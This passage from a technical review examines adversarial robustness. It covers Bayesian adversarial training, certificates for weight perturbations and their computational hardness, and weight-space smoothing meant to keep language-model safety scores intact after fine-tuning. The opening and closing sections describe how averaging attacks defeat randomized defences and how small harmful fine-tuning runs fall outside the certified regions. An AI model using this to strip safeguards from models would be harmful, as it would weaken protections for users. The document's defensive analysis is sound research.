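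Preble and colleagues used attacks from a standard toolbox and don't mention averaging the prediction over noise draws, which makes the gradient's sign more reliable. Suppose the noise in a pixel's gradient is three times as large as the signal. One draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, and an average over 50 draws gives it 99% of the time. Taking many small steps averages out some of the noise, but it may not be enough. Using Square doesn't remove the need for averaging, because Square decides which changes to keep by comparing the network's outputs, and noise affects those comparisons too.

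Attacks that average over a defence's randomness have reduced similar gains before. Xuanqing Liu and colleagues (2018) combined adversarial training with random weights, and Zimmermann (2019) found that the reported robustness shrank considerably when the attack averaged its gradients. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested its own defence, which alters images at random, against an attacker who averaged over eight random versions at each step, and the defence kept only a small advantage over the undefended network. The paper's earlier attacks had been generated on a substitute network, so averaging wasn't the only change.

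The size of the benefit in Preble and colleagues' work is also unclear. Their text gives an accuracy of 55% under AutoPGD at a strength of 0.166, but their table gives 33% at 0.16. The text also gives 55% at a strength of 0.10, which is probably the correct strength for that figure. They found that ordinary adversarial training worked better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a strength of 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

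### Adversarial training within Bayesian inference

Adversarial training, the obvious remedy, is hard to combine with Bayesian inference. The simple approach replaces each training image with an adversarial one while fitting the approximate posterior. Feng and colleagues object that the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model, because the data change during training. Ye and Zhu (2018) tried to avoid this by alternating between sampling weights that fit the attacked data and sampling attacks that raise the loss under those weights. No single joint distribution can favour both low and high loss, so the procedure has no valid posterior to converge to.

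That proof comes from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, who instead build the attacker into the model. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$ over altered inputs, given the clean input and the network's weights. In their training-time defence, the label depends on the altered input, so the posterior becomes

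$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big].$$

This is a proper posterior for a model that explicitly includes an attack. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker always picks the worst input and the learner keeps only the best set of weights.

The logarithm of the expectation is hard to optimise, so Arce and colleagues minimise the average loss over attacks instead. This is safe for a defender because the average loss is an upper bound on the loss that matters, so lowering it limits that loss. It is a poor objective for an attacker, who may raise the bound without raising the loss itself.

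The other defence works at prediction time. It treats the clean input as unknown and predicts with a weighted average over the training images that an attacker could plausibly have turned into the one received. An "online" version also gives more weight to posterior samples that explain the received image better. The defence reduces to randomized smoothing if the attacker only adds Gaussian noise, all clean inputs are equally likely beforehand, and the learner keeps a single set of weights.

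The experiments used small Bayesian convolutional networks on MNIST, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2. For comparison, a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.3 has an L2 norm of 8.4. The mixed attacker in the table adds noise alone 40% of the time and otherwise uses one of three one-step attacks. The learned attacker is a second network trained alongside the Bayesian network.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | Two-stage attack |
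|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training with a fixed one-step attack | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| The same attack with random noise added | 96% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixed attacker | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Learned attacker, half the images clean | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Prediction-time defence, online | 89% | 81% | 84% |

The PGD column is the better guide to worst-case accuracy, because the second stage of the other attack, which was meant to change the entropy, seems to have moved many images back across the decision boundary.

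Training against a random attacker clearly helped, but the comparison with ordinary adversarial training is less convincing. The baseline was trained on one-step attacks, while the standard method of Mądry and colleagues uses many steps. The baseline scored only 44% even against one-step attacks, so it may have been poorly tuned. The high score of the prediction-time defence would also be much weaker evidence of robustness if the attack's gradients didn't account for the defence, and the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

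The training-time defence is much more practical than the online defence. With the mixed attacker, each training step took 4.69 milliseconds instead of 2.48, and predictions took no extra time. The online defence took 2.47 seconds per MNIST image, over 1,000 times as long as an ordinary Bayesian prediction, even though it used only five posterior samples and 100 training images.

The defences also made uncertainty more useful under attack. Arce and colleagues mixed images of digits with images of clothing, attacked both, and kept the half with the lowest entropy. Networks trained against the mixed or learned attacker were the most accurate on the images they kept, at every attack strength.

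In regression, the defence's benefit varied with the dataset. On wine quality, PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19, but raised the error of the network trained against a learned attacker only from 0.79 to 0.90. On California house prices, the network trained against the mixed attacker had a larger error under PGD than the undefended network (0.52 against 0.43), although it did better against the two-stage attack. A developer therefore can't assume the defence will help on a new dataset without testing it.

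*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) samples attacks from a distribution instead of searching for the worst one, which replaces the maximum loss in adversarial training with an average. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds a posterior from the loss on attacked inputs and proves bounds on the posterior's error on new data, but only for linear regression.

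## Certificates that cover a range of weights

A search over weights can miss the most harmful change, and a random sample almost certainly will. A certificate for weights avoids this by covering every setting in a range. Interval bound propagation carries a range of inputs through fixed weights, and the simplest certificate for weights extends it by giving each weight a range too.

### A two-neuron example

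When a weight and the value it multiplies both have a range, the lowest and highest products occur at the ends of those ranges, so it is enough to multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the lowest and highest results. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of its input range gives the ends of its output range.

An example network has one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons with input weights 1 and 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output score is the first neuron's value minus the second's. A positive score means "cat", and at $x=1$ the score is 0.5. In the table, each of the four weights can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction.

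| Quantity | $x$ fixed at 1 | $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| Second neuron | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.66 |
| First neuron times its output weight | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.729 to 1.331 |
| Second neuron times its output weight | −0.66 to −0.36 | −0.726 to −0.324 |
| Score | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.003 to 1.007 |

The score stays positive in both columns, so the prediction is certainly "cat". But the lower bound of 0.003 in the last column is loose, since the true lowest score is 0.135. The interval calculation uses 0.9 for $x$ in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second, but $x$ can't have both values at once. If $x$ varies by 0.2, the calculated lower bound is −0.144 and the proof fails, although the score never falls below 0.12.

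Linear bound propagation reduces this error. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs and weights instead of by two numbers, so the bounds can reflect that both neurons receive the same $x$. The method takes roughly $K$ times as much computation for a network with $K$ hidden layers.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Weng and colleagues (2020) developed an early method for certifying that a prediction stays the same under bounded weight changes. According to Tsai and colleagues, that work also showed that training with weight sensitivity in mind preserves more accuracy after rounding, but the certificate requires an extra optimisation step. Tsai and colleagues instead derived a formula. If each weight in one layer changes by at most $\epsilon$, the gap between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ changes by at most

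$$\epsilon\;\lVert z\rVert_1\;\lVert W^{\text{last}}_i-W^{\text{last}}_j\rVert_1\;\prod_k \lVert W^{k}\rVert_{\text{row}}.$$

Here $z$ is the list of values entering the changed layer, $W^{\text{last}}_i$ is the list of last-layer weights for class $i$, and the product runs over the layers in between. The norm $\lVert W^k\rVert_{\text{row}}$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron of layer $k$. In the two-neuron example with $x=1$, changing only the first-layer weights by 0.1 gives a bound of $0.1\times1\times2=0.2$. This bound is exact, because lowering the first weight by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reduces the score from 0.5 to 0.3.

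The formula is much less accurate for deep networks. Suppose each neuron in the intermediate layers has 128 incoming weights of size 0.05 with random signs. Each of these layers multiplies the bound by 6.4, so three multiply it by 262. Independent errors would mostly cancel, and each layer would shrink them to about 0.57 of their previous size. The bound has to allow for errors that add together in the worst way at every layer, even if no actual weight change could cause this.

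Evans and Tanner give a bound for changes spread over several layers. If the top score leads by $\gamma$ and the scores change by at most $L_w$ times the L2 norm of the weight change, only a weight change of norm at least $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,L_w)$ can alter the prediction. For the last layer alone, $L_w$ is the norm of the features and the bound equals the exact minimum given earlier. For trained networks, they estimate $L_w$, and if the estimate is too low, the certified distance will be too large.

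### Exact verification is harder for weights

A theorem in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) helps explain why nobody has a practical method for computing these ranges exactly. The paper compares the difficulty of verifying a network over a range of inputs with that of verifying it over a range of weights. With fixed weights, a ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are on, so a verifier can try on/off patterns and solve a linear problem for each. This doesn't work when the weights are uncertain, because the network multiplies unknown quantities together. If the input is 1, a path through weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $ab$, so a question about the outputs can encode a system of polynomial equations.

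Wurm proved that deciding whether some weights in the allowed ranges produce an unsafe output is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems that can be reduced in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains all of NP and may be larger. The result holds even for networks without any activation function, although linear programming can solve the same questions about inputs to these networks in polynomial time. It also holds when the ranges are very narrow, so making hardware more precise doesn't remove the difficulty. For ReLU networks, proving that every allowed setting of the weights is safe is complete for the complementary class, $\forall\mathbb{R}$.

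Wurm points out that the problem with weights as variables has no polynomial-size reformulation that fits an existing mixed-integer linear programming verifier, unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP. Practical methods therefore have to accept that some proofs will fail on safe networks, as the interval proof did for the two neurons.

These are worst-case results, and they leave some common cases open. The proof uses weights that appear on two connections each. Convolutional layers also reuse weights, but Wurm doesn't know how hard the problem is for networks where each weight appears once and varies independently. The difficulty of checking for a fault in a single weight is also unknown. In the hard cases, safety depends on whether an output can be exactly zero, so the theorem is less relevant to a tester who would accept a small margin of error.

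### Two meanings of robustness for a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network needs a certificate that covers its whole posterior. In practice, this means whichever approximation to the posterior the developer uses. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties. Let $T$ be a region of inputs, such as an L-infinity ball around an image, and let $S$ be the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing weights that are safe for every input in the region:

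$$P_{\text{safe}}=P_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big(f(x;w)\in S\ \text{ for all } x\in T\big).$$

Decision robustness means that the prediction averaged over the posterior is acceptable for every input in $T$.

A network can have either property without the other. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, and each gives the correct class a probability of 1% at a single weak point in $T$, different for each network, and 99% everywhere else. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, because an attacker can fool every network. But the averaged probability of the correct class never falls below 89%, so the decision is robust.

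Suppose instead that six of the ten networks give the correct class a probability of 51% throughout $T$, and the other four give it 1%. In a two-class problem, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 60%, but the averaged probability is 31%, so the averaged prediction is wrong everywhere in $T$. A developer who deploys the averaged prediction therefore needs a certificate of decision robustness. Probabilistic robustness matters when the system draws one set of weights and predicts with that set alone.

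### Certifying boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues bound $P_{\text{safe}}$ from below as follows.

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior.

2. Build a box around it, for example 2.5 posterior standard deviations either way for each weight.

3. Carry the box and the whole input region $T$ through the network, using interval or linear bounds.

4. If every possible output is in $S$, add the box to the safe list.

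5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probability of the safe boxes, correcting for any overlap.

One minus the total probability of the boxes in which every weight setting fails is an upper bound. An attack on the input can help find such boxes, since a box qualifies if a single input makes every weight setting in it fail.

For decision robustness, no box has to be safe. The lower bound on the averaged probability of class $c$ is

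$$\sum_i P(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\;w\in J_i} p(c\mid x,w),$$

where the $J_i$ are non-overlapping boxes and weights outside them count as giving class $c$ a probability of zero. Suppose the boxes hold 80% of the posterior, and the correct class has a probability of at least 90% throughout all of them. The averaged probability is then at least 72%, which certifies the prediction. For the upper bound, the uncovered 20% counts as giving class $c$ a probability of 1.

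Hamiltonian Monte Carlo represents the posterior as a finite list of weight settings, so the boxes have zero width and the method reduces to an ordinary certificate for each network on the list. The proof is easier but covers only those networks. The same shortcut works for any Bayesian network deployed with a fixed set of samples.

### What the experiments certified

The table gives the main results of Wicker and colleagues. All the input regions are boxes or L-infinity balls.

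| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 40 networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units | About 74% of input regions safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided |
| Strength of concrete | One hidden layer of 100 units | Typically safe up to a radius of 0.03 and unsafe by 0.06 |
| Output of a power plant | One hidden layer of 100 units | Typically safe up to 0.18 and unsafe by 0.32 |
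| MNIST digits | One hidden layer of 128 units | Average lower bound for the true class above 50% up to a radius of 0.075 |
| Two types of traffic sign | Two convolutional layers and one other, 471,000 weights | 53.8% of 250 images certified correct at 2/255 |

For the collision networks, "safe" means that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 98% and "unsafe" that it is below 5%. The 1.8 million regions cover the whole input space, and certifying them took 61 hours. The networks were 92% accurate, and Wicker and colleagues conclude that about 18% of their decisions were correct but not robust. Since 6% of the regions were undecided, a more cautious estimate is 12% to 18%.

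Before relying on the fraction certified as safe, readers also need to check how the released code calculates the probability of a box. If the posterior treats the weights as independent, that probability is the product of the probabilities for the individual weights. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either way holds 98.8% of the probability for one weight, but only about 0.0004% for 1,000 weights together. The collision networks have about 5,000 weights, so the reported five boxes of this width per region can't hold 98% of the posterior under this formula. One box could if it extended about 4.6 standard deviations either way, but the output bounds would be much looser.

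A tester who accepts a small chance of error can avoid the problem by sampling weights from the posterior and certifying each sampled network separately. If 459 sampled networks in a row are certified, the tester can say with 99% confidence that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 99%, by the calculation used earlier for random weight changes. Wicker and colleagues cite earlier methods that give such statistical bounds, but they prefer bounds with no probability of error. That preference makes sense for safety-critical systems, but a statistical bound near 99% is more useful than a guaranteed bound near zero.

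Certificates can also guarantee that a network stays uncertain about unfamiliar images. The MNIST network gave images of clothing a confidence of at most about 25%, and the proof showed that no attacker with a budget of 0.06 could raise this above 40%. At a budget of 0.10, the proof gave no guarantee. For the traffic-sign network, the method certified that confidence would stay below 55% on 398 of 400 images of random noise, which is close to the 50% of a random guess between its two classes. However, this network wasn't very confident to begin with, and it labelled only 72% of ordinary test images correctly.

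The bounds became looser as Wicker and colleagues made their MNIST networks wider or deeper. More layers add more interval errors, and more weights make it harder for a few boxes to hold much of the posterior. They estimate that the number of boxes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

### Training a Bayesian network for certification

The traffic-sign network was less accurate because it had been trained to make the proof succeed. Ordinary Bayesian training gave 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues could then certify neither the correctness nor the uncertainty of the network's predictions on any image they tested.

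The training method comes from Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*. It changes how strongly each training example supports a given weight setting. Instead of using only the probability of the true label $y$ on the clean image, it uses

$$\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}p(y\mid x+\delta,w),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the clean image. Interval bounds supply a lower limit for the minimum. Suppose two weight settings both give the true label 99% on a clean image, but their worst-case probabilities are 90% and 10%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the example supports them at 0.945 and 0.545. Ten such examples favour the first setting by a factor of about 246, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference would treat the two equally.

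This training roughly doubled the largest radius that Wicker and colleagues could certify. Certified accuracy reached 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion-MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, which is only an eighth of the usual budget. These figures come from proofs, so they don't depend on the strength of an attack. They apply to the average of a finite number of sampled networks and don't cover the rest of the posterior.

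### Smoothing over weights

Interval methods are far too loose for a language model with billions of weights. Smoothing still works at that size because it treats the model as a black box. Chen and colleagues apply the argument behind randomized smoothing to weights instead of inputs, which also gave the earlier bound for replaced tokens. If a model has an average score of $p$ (between 0 and 1) under weight noise $\sigma$, and fine-tuning moves its weights by a distance $r$, the average score under the same noise is still at least

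$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

The guarantee holds for any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning designed to do harm, but only over a tiny distance. With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.01$, moving the weights by 0.01 lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61. The noise is much larger, with a norm of about $0.01\sqrt{7\times10^9}=837$ in a model with 7 billion weights, but almost none of it points in the direction an attacker would choose. As with smoothing over inputs, nobody can prove a better bound from the average score alone.

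Chen and colleagues list seven distances between pairs of real models, all longer than the 0.01 they set for the guaranteed region. The last column of the table shows how much noise a model would have to withstand, while keeping an average score of 0.9, for the theorem to guarantee a score of 0.5 after the change.

| Change | Distance | Noise $\sigma$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 | 0.055 |
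| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca (general instructions), low learning rate | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The same, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its base model | 25.98 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its official 1M version | 152.06 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's distilled version | 358.99 | 280 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 1,421 |

The largest noise at which Chen and colleagues report a safety score of 0.9 is $\sigma=0.03$, and even at that noise level the guaranteed score after the AdvBench run is only 0.14. More sampling wouldn't help much. Even if 100,000 draws at $\sigma=0.01$ were all safe, the guaranteed score would fall below 0.5 at a distance of about 0.039.

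The region of 0.01 is also large relative to the noise. Chen and colleagues list it with $\sigma=0.003$, where an average score of 0.9 guarantees only 0.02 after a move of 0.01. Guaranteeing 0.5 at that distance would require a starting average score of 0.9996.

They say that common fine-tuning at least stays within the region that is flat in random directions, which has a radius of about 251, although DeepSeek's distilled model is outside it. But fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction, so flatness within that radius guarantees nothing for it.

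The theorem also concerns the fine-tuned model with fresh noise added to its weights. Someone who fine-tunes a public model to do harm has no reason to add the noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single noisy copy will score close to the average, citing a bound that depends on how fast the score can change with the weights. But a pass-or-fail score changes in jumps, so its rate of change has no finite limit.

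### Training a language model to withstand noise

The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so Chen and colleagues tried to train models that withstand more noise. Their optimizer, GO, adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original weights. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights in several ways, then measured its loss on the original kind of text after adding noise or fine-tuning on other data. All the models in the table started with a loss between 3.05 and 3.11.

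| Training | After noise, $\sigma=0.035$ | After fine-tuning on web text (C4) | On mathematics | On code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (standard) | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| Continuous dropout, low noise | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| SAM, $\rho=1$ | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

GO gave the lowest loss in every column, which is encouraging for developers who want later fine-tuning to do less damage. The results don't support Chen and colleagues' stronger claim that resistance to noise is an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Continuous dropout made the model much more resistant to noise than standard training did, but fine-tuning then damaged it more than it damaged the model trained the standard way.

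The noise also moved the weights much farther than fine-tuning did, with a norm of about 394 compared with about 3.9. Yet fine-tuning raised the GO model's loss on C4 by 3.58, while the noise raised it by 0.41. Resistance to random noise may help predict which model will forget less, but it doesn't give an upper bound on how much a model will forget.
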